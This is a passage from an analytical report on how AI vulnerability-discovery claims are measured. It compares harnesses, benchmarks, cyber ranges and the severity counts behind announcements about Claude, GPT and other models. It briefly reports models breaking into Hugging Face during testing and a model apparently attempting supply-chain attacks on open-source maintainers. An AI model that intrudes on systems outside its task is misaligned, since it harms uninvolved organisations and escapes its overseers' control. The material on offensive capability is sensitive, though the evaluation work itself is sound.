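"Without a custom harness" needs some qualification, because Claude Code is itself a harness, though a general one that most customers use for ordinary programming. On the podcast, Carlini said that most of the 500 came from programs in OSS-Fuzz, a long-running project whose contributors had already prepared entry points for fuzzers. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, confirmed the memory errors automatically. Connecting Firefox probably took a colleague a couple of weeks. The search therefore needed little new engineering, partly because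 other people had done much of the work years before.

A better model makes a large difference when the loop stays the same. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of a talk by Carlini, reports that two older models, released roughly four and six months before Opus 4.6, found only a small fraction of the Linux vulnerabilities it found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave three models one run at each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. The highest grade Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached was 3, once each. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

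A simple harness can still be expensive to run. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

### Replications of Mythos Preview's findings

Anthropic used that OpenBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, to show what its restricted new model could do. Two researchers soon argued that the model deserved less of the credit.

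One of them, Niels Provos, had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos (2026) called vulnerability discovery "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". His open-source framework, IronCurtain, has a coordinating agent that never reads the target's code. This agent keeps a journal of what the other agents have tried and chooses which specialised agent to start next.

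Provos's first replication was partial. He pointed the workflow at the old code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but could not demonstrate it, because the framework could not run OpenBSD. He then worked outside the framework, guiding Claude Opus 4.6 by hand until it produced the crash. This shows that an older model could recognise and trigger the flaw with expert help, but because Provos already knew where the flaw was, it doesn't show that the model would have found it among OpenBSD's other files. In a later post, Provos says he reproduced the result with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese company Z.AI.

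Provos's new findings are better evidence. After he improved the workflow, it found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in one of them and produced a test that confirmed it. Provos still helped with the full demonstration of one flaw and used a stronger model to assess the severity of another. A run cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM cost roughly as much as Sonnet because it needed 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per run instead of 10 million.

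The title of Provos's post overstates his results. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow, and he concedes that a model's quality limits what a harness can get out of it. His evidence supports the narrower claim that several models weaker than Mythos Preview were good enough by April 2026.

The other challenge came from AISLE, a company that builds an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested eight models, most of them small or cheap, on code containing two of Mythos Preview's best-known findings. Each model received the relevant code, some background and one question, but no tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, a missing length check much like Kennelbook's. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens.

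The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it in full, another came close, and the rest missed important parts or denied that there was a problem. In a separate replication by Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

### Why the right function is a large hint

Recognising a flaw in a function is much easier than finding that function in a whole code base. Someone shown only the ten lines that store the animal's name, and told that the name comes from a stranger, has a good chance of noticing that nothing checks its length. Someone given all of Kennelbook must first find those ten lines among perhaps 200,000, and must also work out whether a stranger's input can reach them, since the missing check would be harmless if another part of the program had already shortened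 the name.

Fort's tests removed both difficulties. He told the models in background notes that the length in the FreeBSD function came from the network, and in some prompts he also hinted at the kind of error to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. Fort had already acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

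His defence is that a good harness narrows the search in the same way. This is partly right, since Intruder's pipeline does give its models small pieces of relevant code. But a hint about the kind of error is harder to automate. A harness that cannot select the right hint in advance must try many on every function, and each attempt could produce another false alarm.

False alarms were already common in AISLE's tests. After an outside critic found that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort gave the repaired version to seven models. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less suspicious than a repaired function. But real flaws are so rare that even at a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber them, which is why XBOW relies on validators. Fort concludes that the surrounding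 system is essential for catching such errors. That is true, but it also means that the small models had not matched Mythos Preview by themselves.

Forescout's tests give some idea of how much harder it is to find flaws in a whole code base than in a short sample. All eight models tested recognised the flaws in two short code samples, but only three ever found a qualifying flaw in the full OpenNDS code base. Kimi K2.5 completed all four of Forescout's small exercises, including the two that required an exploit, but produced only false positives in five runs on OpenNDS.

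In a reply on LessWrong, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from AISLE's full system, which he says matches or beats Mythos Preview on public evidence. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. This is a fairer comparison, because AISLE's system had to search for the vulnerabilities. But AISLE uses a range of models, sometimes including Anthropic's, so its record shows that the whole system works but not how much a cheap model contributed.

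### The argument for crediting the whole system

Attackers can build harnesses too. On this argument, a model's danger depends on the best system somebody might build around it, so testing the model alone understates the risk. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. It cites AgentFlow, a project that optimises the harness. With the same model, scores on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow's search for better harnesses also helped an open-weight model find ten zero-days in a production browser, though it used 192 graphics processors for a week.

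The argument is sound as a guide to risk. The GTG-1002 operators did build a harness, and Provos's results suggest that a skilled person can now use an open-weight model to find real zero-days. Riegler and colleagues accept that the required expertise is a barrier for the typical attacker, though not for states or organised criminals.

The distinction between a general model and a system built for the task is less useful for deciding whether AI found something. Riegler and colleagues planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a pipeline built around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The pipeline found all nine. Without the hand-made components, the model could not trigger any of them, though it pointed to two of the faulty lines. Conventional pattern matching and prepared test inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and the one finding credited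 to the model duplicated another component's.

The researchers had also refined the pipeline against those same nine flaws, so its perfect score means little. The gap between nine and zero is more informative because it shows that a system containing a language model can find vulnerabilities with the model contributing little. Anyone who credits "AI" with a system's findings should therefore check what the system would find with a much weaker model, or none.

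### The argument for little task-specific engineering

Someone interested in the progress of general AI may want a stricter rule that counts a discovery only if people did little engineering for that task. Conventional programs have found zero-days for decades because experts designed them to. If experts must also build a new harness for each kind of software, the discovery shows what those experts can do with a model, but is weaker evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

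Carlini's loop comes closest to meeting this rule, since he used one prompt for every content management system he tested. Intruder's pipeline does not, because its rules describe how WordPress plugins receive input. Provos's workflow falls between the two. It was built to find vulnerabilities and improved through his work on OpenBSD, but then ran on other projects without manual steering during discovery.

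But "little" is hard to define. A sensible measure might be the expert time needed to move the system to a different kind of program, but even the plain loop took weeks of work for Firefox. Models can also do the engineering. Carlini asked Claude to write the prompt and the agent that used it, and it would be odd to deny a model credit for using a harness it wrote itself.

It is also uncertain whether harnesses will matter less as models improve. Carlini says that a harness designed for one model often holds back the next, because it contains rules written to suit the first model's weaknesses. He recalled a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 40% in the original harness and about 92% after he replaced it with Claude Code. Cloudflare, which built its own system for auditing code, calls the harness "the bit that lasts", but it recommends a harness that works with any model, so it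 disagrees with Carlini less than that phrase suggests.

Figures for general programming tasks tend to support Carlini. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, the older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. AgentFlow's much wider range suggests that a bad harness can still severely limit a good model.

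### A comparison that would settle the credit

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, evaluators need at least four tests on the same target, running a weaker and a stronger model each in a plain and an elaborate harness. A model without a harness cannot open files or run programs, so the plain harness could be a general agent such as Claude Code, given a single question.

Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest to this design. They searched a production program whose flaws were not yet public, using two runs for each combination. One version of the harness used a minimal prompt, and another used a prompt engineered by experts, which included a list of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false positives. The table below uses their average counts of confirmed security flaws to compare three pairs of models. GPT-5.5, the stronger model in each pair, found 80 flaws with the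 minimal prompt and 86.5 with the engineered one.

| Weaker model | Flaws found, minimal prompt | Flaws found, engineered prompt | Model's share of the gain | Prompt's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 90% | 10% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 58% | 42% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 9% | 91% |

The gain is the difference in flaws found between the weaker model with the minimal prompt and GPT-5.5 with the engineered prompt. For GLM-5.1 it is 86.5 − 30.5 = 56 flaws. Changing the model first adds 49.5, and then changing the prompt adds 6.5. In the opposite order, the prompt adds 41 and the model adds 15. Neither order is more correct, so the calculation averages them, which gives the model 32.25 of the 56 flaws, or 58%. Economists use this method, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit between partners.

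The model's share ranges from 9% to 90% on the same target with the same two prompts, depending on which weaker model it is compared with. The harness's share therefore can't be stated without naming that model. The exact percentages are uncertain because each combination was run only twice, and a model's count could shift by a third between runs. Every version also used the same automatic file selection and the same recheck of reports, so the table measures the value of a better prompt and probably understates the value of the whole harness.

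More elaborate help did not always improve results. When Galea Curmi and Wilde added to the engineered prompt a map of how the program's functions connect, Gemma, the weakest of the four models, found more flaws than with that prompt alone, but the other three found fewer.

A fair comparison also needs equal budgets. The engineered prompt more than doubled GLM-5.1's findings, but it raised the cost of a run from $13.30 to $70.80. The same money would have paid for about five runs with the minimal prompt, which together would have found more than a single run did, because repeated runs turn up different flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for security agents, gives every combination of model and harness the same budget of $10 and 90 minutes. Failed runs must count towards the budget, because the cost of a successful run alone, such as Anthropic's $50, understates the cost of the search.

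The comparison must also include false positives. With the engineered prompt, the share of GLM-5.1's security reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm rose from 13% to 28%, whereas GPT-5.5's fell from 10% to 6.5%. Cloudflare found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any. Ideally, reviewers would not know which system produced each report. The designers would also finish their harness before anyone chose the target, to prevent the kind of tuning that gave Riegler and colleagues their perfect score.

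Finally, someone would have to record how long people spent building each harness. TrendAI and CHT Security's three days and Carlini's rough estimate for Firefox are among the few figures available. Intruder and Provos have given no figure, and AISLE says only that it spent a year building and operating its system.

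## Test targets, known bugs and real software

Riegler and colleagues' pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities that the researchers had planted in a tiny program. Finding nine unknown flaws in a web browser would be a much greater achievement, but a headline could describe both results as "AI finds nine vulnerabilities". A claim of discovery therefore needs to specify what software the system searched and whether anyone already knew about the flaws.

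### Seven kinds of target

*PACEbench* (2025), a framework for testing AI hacking, sorts earlier tests into knowledge quizzes, puzzle exercises, known vulnerabilities in controlled environments, and simulations of a whole attack. Milestone claims also involve software that people really use, so a complete scale has to go further:

| Target | What it would be for Kennelbook | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
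| Puzzle exercise | A tiny booking page with a secret string behind one flaw | Large code bases, and any doubt that a solution exists |
| Planted bug | The full program, after a tester has removed a length check | The odd mistakes that real programmers make |
| Known bug, reproduced | Last year's version, with a flaw the vendor has since fixed | Novelty, since the answer may be public |
| Simulated network | An imaginary practice with a booking server and an accounts machine | Real staff and, usually, anyone defending the network |
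| Real code before release | The version the vendor plans to ship next month | Users whom the flaw could harm |
| Released software | The current version, on a researcher's laptop | Local settings, firewalls and monitoring |
| Defended live system | A working practice's server, with someone watching for intruders | Controlled conditions for comparing one AI system with another |

The order is only approximate, because the software and its surroundings can each be more or less realistic. A more realistic target is also not always harder to break into. A neglected live server with a default password may be easier than an expert-level puzzle.

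Capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles, are close to useless for comparing the best models. No model could complete the expert-level exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview also completed the six longest tasks in a related set of short, self-contained tasks on every attempt. Each of the six would take experts at least eight hours. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that capture-the-flag tests are nearing saturation, and recommends adding active defenders.

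### Planted bugs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A tester who plants bugs in a program knows how many were added and can calculate what share of them a system missed. Nobody can do this for an ordinary program, because its total number of flaws is unknown.

DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Irregular noted that the finalists together detected 86% of these flaws in the August 2025 final, up from 37% a year earlier. Any single system may have found fewer. By DARPA's count, they also found 18 vulnerabilities that its staff had not planted.

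Only the 18 real flaws count towards a milestone about unknown vulnerabilities. A high score on planted bugs probably overstates the share of real flaws a system would catch, because testers tend to plant recognisable kinds of flaw, whereas the real ones still present in a well-tested program are those that earlier tools and reviewers missed. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, an 86% detection rate would imply about 21 real flaws in total (18 ÷ 0.86), and it is hard to believe that the systems missed only three.

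### What "zero-day" meant in 2024 research

Known bugs are real mistakes in real code, and researchers can check an agent's answer against a published record. But the agent may also have access to that record. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers at the University of Illinois show how much an agent's results depend on the information it has.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested a simple GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws, nearly all with CVE numbers. They call a vulnerability "one-day" if it is public but a particular system has not yet patched it. The agent had a terminal, a browser and web search. Given the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. Without the description, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one (7%), so it had difficulty exploiting flaws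 as well as finding them.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the paper's title in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the NVD. An agent with web search could have retrieved and adapted them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without internet access, it failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits contained. He concluded that the paper demonstrated an intelligent scanner and crawler, which is useful for automation but not "autonomous hacking".

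Both sides would expect the fall from 87% to 7%, because a CVE description both explains the flaw and tells the agent what to search for. The fall therefore does not settle this dispute. GPT-4's success on nine of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended also does little to settle it, since a search engine finds recent pages too. The agent's search records would have answered the question, but the researchers released neither these nor their prompts. Rohlf showed that copying was possible and fairly likely, but did not show that it happened.

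*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, appeared two months later. Its design avoided most of Rohlf's objection. The flaws had become public after GPT-4's training cutoff, the agents received no descriptions of them, and the researchers checked by hand that the agents did not look them up. A planning agent explored each website and sent in specialist agents, most of them prepared for one type of attack. In the revised version of the paper, the system exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts, while two open-source scanners exploited none of the flaws.

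Every one of these "zero-days" already had a CVE number. Zhu and colleagues defined a zero-day in one place as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the system, and in another as one unknown to the agent. Suppose Kennelbook's vendor fixes the missing length check in March and publishes the details. In May, a researcher gives an agent the February version without mentioning the flaw. Neither the agent nor a practice that never reads security notices knows about the flaw, so it is a zero-day under both definitions. It is not one in the ordinary sense, because the vendor has known about it for months and a fix exists.

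The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2024) that the agents were not finding new vulnerabilities, and his commenters argued at length about the definition. "Rediscovery" is a better word for what the agents did. Rediscovery is still a fair test of search, although the researchers included only flaws they could exploit themselves, so every website was certain to contain an exploitable flaw.

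On one website, an agent got its own script to run through a feature other than the one in the CVE entry. This did not count as solving the task, even though the weakness, if nobody had reported it, was closer to a true zero-day than anything on the list.

### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Newer benchmarks mostly use known bugs to measure a later step, turning a flaw into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (the part of Chrome that runs code from websites). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to make the target run commands, and it proves success by retrieving a secret it could not otherwise read.

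The main results come from targets with several standard defences switched off, such as the one that shuffles a program's memory layout so that attackers can't predict it. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on:

| Type of software | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, defences off → on | GPT-5.5, defences off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
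| V8 | 185 | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 |

Mythos Preview's success rate was 17% without the defences and about 5% with them. These scores date from May 2026 and don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol or the two Astra models that OpenAI released later in the year. OpenAI was running a newer test on the same benchmark in July when its models broke into Hugging Face.

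The scores also leave out some real successes. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks but received credit for only 120, because in the other 90 it used a different flaw from the one assigned. Mythos Preview lost credit for 69 tasks for the same reason. Sometimes the agent abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for another. Some of these other flaws may already have been well known, since the software was out of date, so they can't all count as discoveries. Excluding these successes makes comparisons between models fairer, but an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

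*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a narrower and better-defended target. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, all reported since 2024, with every standard defence on. It scores them on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running commands, because a pass-or-fail result would not show where a model gets stuck. Many earlier benchmarks covered only the easier steps. *CyberGym* (2025), for example, mainly tested whether an agent could reproduce a known flaw by triggering a crash, and the best agent at the time succeeded on 22% of tasks.

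In May 2026, Mythos Preview managed to run commands by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own harness. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of Mythos's exploits was more reliable than the best previous human attempt. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, as Gooding (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. ExploitBench can therefore no longer show whether a newer model is better.

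Tests that use known bugs in V8 with the defences on can still differ widely in difficulty. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of ExploitBench's flaws and 9% of ExploitGym's. Two differences probably explain much of this gap. ExploitBench supplies the official fix, which shows exactly where the mistake was, whereas ExploitGym withholds it. ExploitGym also includes many crashes that fuzzers found, some of which may be impossible to exploit.

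Neither benchmark has active defenders to notice an attack or try to stop it. The only defences are features of the software.

Known bugs can still be dangerous because many people install updates late. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws by itself. Anthropic compares this with a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. An AI system that shortens the time needed to exploit known bugs helps attackers even if it finds no new ones.

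### Simulated company networks

An exploit is only one step in most intrusions, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

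Both ranges were soft targets, with vulnerabilities that the designers had arranged in a sequence and no active defenders or defensive tools. Setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI said it could not tell from The Last Ones whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, partly answers that. It is meant to be a hardened target, a system with up-to-date defences that skilled attackers find hard to enter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers strengthened the security controls and did not plant any route in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

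| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows how much the target matters. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that the same model had nearly completed The Last Ones. "AI takes over a company network" would have been a fair description of what models could do on The Last Ones, but readers would have learned almost nothing from it about what they could do on the second range.

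Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were 78%, a run of 12 would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the real rate is probably higher. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, since all 12 attempts were on the same one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

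Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team is a bigger limitation than the missing safeguards, because the median run took more than 15 hours, which would give real defenders most of a day to notice the attacker and shut it out. But the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and many companies have nobody watching their networks overnight.

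The models also developed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Because there was no planted route to follow, this behaviour is better evidence of autonomy than the number of steps completed.

### The SQLite flaw that never shipped

Simulated networks and unreleased code have no users. Big Sleep's first real finding was in unreleased code.

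Google Project Zero used variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from an earlier fix and looks for similar mistakes that remain. The team collected recent changes to the SQLite database engine and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent each change with the programmer's note and asked it to look for related problems. The team reasoned that a concrete starting point suited the language models of 2024 better than an open-ended search.

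The change that led to the discovery was large and only loosely related to the flaw. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, first tried to adapt a test that came with the change. The test needed a missing component, so the agent switched to a feature built into SQLite. While pursuing a vague suspicion, it crashed the program through a slightly different mistake. SQLite sometimes uses −1 as a marker in place of a column number. One function treated the marker as an ordinary number, so it could write just outside the memory reserved for it. The agent then accurately explained the cause of the crash.

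Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. No official release had contained it, so users were never at risk. Google presented the finding as the first of its kind in widely used software. People who doubt this claim can point to the earlier change that served as a hint, or to the flaw's absence from any official release.

Excluding every variant of an earlier bug would be too strict. Google chose to search for variants partly because attackers kept finding and using variants of flaws that software makers had already fixed, and those variants are zero-days. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a class of vulnerability from an instance of it. For example, security researchers had known about one class since at least 2011, and attackers still used a new instance of it against Microsoft ten years later.

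A hint reduces the credit for the search, but how much depends on the hint. Google's exploit_agent earns the least credit because it only worked out what published fixes had repaired. An agent that read a fix for Kennelbook's animal-name field and then found the same missing check in the owner-name field would have discovered something new, but the fix would have shown it what mistake to look for. Big Sleep got less help, because the change directed it to part of the program without showing it the mistake.

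The second doubt is more serious: although the flaw was a zero-day, an attacker could not have used it against anyone running an official release. It also seems to have been fairly new, because an older copy of the same function did not contain it. By contrast, the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found later had gone undetected through decades of scrutiny.

The SQLite flaw may have been hard to find. Google ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without rediscovering it, though the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would do at least as well as the agent. The finding is best counted as a new vulnerability in real code, but it doesn't meet a definition that requires released software. Google's phrase "widely used" describes SQLite as a whole better than the version that contained the flaw.

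Big Sleep's later SQLite finding, CVE-2025-6965, satisfies that definition because it affected released versions before 3.50.2. Its weakness as a milestone is that the search began with a clue from people, and attackers apparently already knew about the flaw. Google said in July 2025 that its threat intelligence had shown signs of attackers preparing to use an SQLite flaw, and that Big Sleep had then found it. The flaw was still a zero-day, because the developers didn't know about it. By late 2025, Big Sleep's public list had grown to more than 70 vulnerabilities in SQLite and other widely used programs, so whether a particular finding counted mattered mainly for dating the first success.

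### Tests that find real vulnerabilities

A test can also produce a real discovery by accident. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for leading AI developers, was adding more realistic software to its tests in 2025 when its system reported three zero-days. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. All three received CVE numbers, and the maintainers fixed them.

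Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark has since made this kind of discovery part of the test. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and gives the model a security objective. While attempting these challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days, some with significant potential impact, in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several more that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

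Irregular's findings count as real discoveries in released software, though not as intrusions. An evaluator chose the software, set the goal and ran everything on its own equipment, but the flaws still expose people using the software until its maker fixes them.

Some FrontierCyber challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability, so a higher score does not prove that a model found anything new. A model might also find a zero-day that isn't enough to reach the objective. A milestone claim should therefore rest on the individual vulnerability rather than the benchmark score.

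Discoveries made during a test have the advantage that the evaluator also records the failures. When a company announces a single impressive zero-day, readers rarely learn how many searches found nothing. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra failed most of the harder challenges, which makes the model's successes easier to interpret.

Outsiders also need enough detail to check the claim. They can look up the Soft Serve and QuickJS flaws, but they have to trust a claim about a zero-day in unnamed "widely deployed software" until the software's maker publishes a fix. The 2025 findings also lack a detail, because Irregular credited its evaluation system without naming a model.

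Some real weaknesses will never appear in the CVE catalogue. AISI tested several models on its own staging platform, a near-copy of a working system, which engineers use to try out changes. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The weakness came from how AISI had set up its platform, not from a flaw in a product, so a milestone that required a CVE number would exclude it, even though the system was real and nobody had planted the weakness.

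## How serious and how exploitable the bugs are

A new flaw in software that millions of people use can still be useless to an attacker. The large counts of 2026 combine flaws that let an attacker take full control of a server with crashes that an attacker may never be able to exploit. A reader who sees "AI finds 500 vulnerabilities" cannot tell how many of each there are.

### Five claims about one bug

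Reports of AI discoveries often merge five separate claims:

| Claim | What it would mean for Kennelbook | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | A test passes a 300-character name straight to the function that stores it, and the function fails | Whether such a name could ever arrive there |
| The maker accepts it as a vulnerability | The vendor treats the crash as a security problem and plans a fix | Whether an outsider could trigger it, since vendors sometimes fix flaws on suspicion |
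| An attacker can reach it in normal use | A stranger can send the long name through the public booking page | What the attacker gains beyond a crash |
| A working exploit exists | A script uses the surplus characters to run commands on a test copy with its defences off | Whether the script would work on a normal server |
| The exploit works with standard defences on | The script also works on an up-to-date server with ordinary settings | Whether anyone would notice and step in |

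A browser's standard defences include a shuffled memory layout and a sandbox, which confines the part that handles web pages so that an attacker who takes over that part cannot reach the rest of the computer.

Not every flaw passes through these stages in order. Some never cause a crash, such as those Mythos Preview found in web applications that let a stranger become an administrator. A crash can also be the attack itself. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the 27-year-old flaw to crash it repeatedly, which might be enough to bring down a company's network.

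Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that, for memory errors, a demonstration crash shows only that somebody can reproduce or reach a bug. In Lee and Brumley's tests on V8, publicly available models routinely reproduced or reached bugs but almost never managed to run commands.

Some crashes can't be turned into an exploit that runs an attacker's commands, even by a perfect attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's designers privately estimated that 60 to 70% of its 898 real vulnerabilities allow such an exploit with the defences off, which would leave 30 to 40% that don't.

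### The counts for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The table compares four of the best-known counts, which stop at different points on this scale. The Firefox figures come from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) and from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The figures for Mythos Preview's search of open-source software are Anthropic's, as of 22 May.

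| | Opus 4.6, open-source software | Opus 4.6, Firefox | Mythos Preview, open-source software | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced count | More than 500 | 22 | 6,202 that the model rated high or critical | 271 |
| Checked by people | All | All | 1,752, of which 1,587 were real | All |
| Rated high or critical by people | All, by Anthropic's account | 14, by Mozilla | 1,094, mostly by outside firms | 180, by Mozilla |
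| Fixed | No total | 22 | 75 | 271 |
| Given a CVE | No total | 22 | No total, but 65 had public advisories | All, inside three shared records |
| Turned into exploits | No total | Two successes, without the sandbox | No total | Mozilla did not generally try |

*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff or outside researchers had confirmed each of the 500 flaws in open-source software, so 500 is a good count of real bugs. But Anthropic had only begun to report them, according to its statement in TechRadar's *Anthropic says its new Opus 4.6 platform found over 500 previously unknown*. Most maintainers had therefore not yet had a chance to judge whether the bugs were vulnerabilities or how serious they were.

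The smaller Firefox project shows how much a software maker's opinion can change the count of bugs. Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues later described all 112 as confirmed true positives, yet only 22 were vulnerabilities. Both figures can be right, because "true positive" here seems to mean a crash that really happens. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into exploits that could read and write files on the target computer. Two succeeded, both in a test environment without the sandbox, and Ben Asher and colleagues say Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them.

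In April, Carlini and colleagues announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. As support, they reported that expert reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. By late May, reviewers had assessed nearly nine times as many reports and were agreeing less. Of the flaws that were real, they kept only 69% at high or critical, even though this test is looser than exact agreement because it treats the two levels alike. The April sample may have contained clearer cases. Anthropic projected that its 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 at high or critical. "Thousands" was therefore a reasonable forecast of what reviewers would eventually confirm, but by late May they had confirmed about 1,100.

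The same update includes an even larger figure of more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, which came from about 50 partner organisations. Most of them had searched their own software, and outsiders can't check most of these findings. Cloudflare contributed 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical, so a summary could accurately cite either number.

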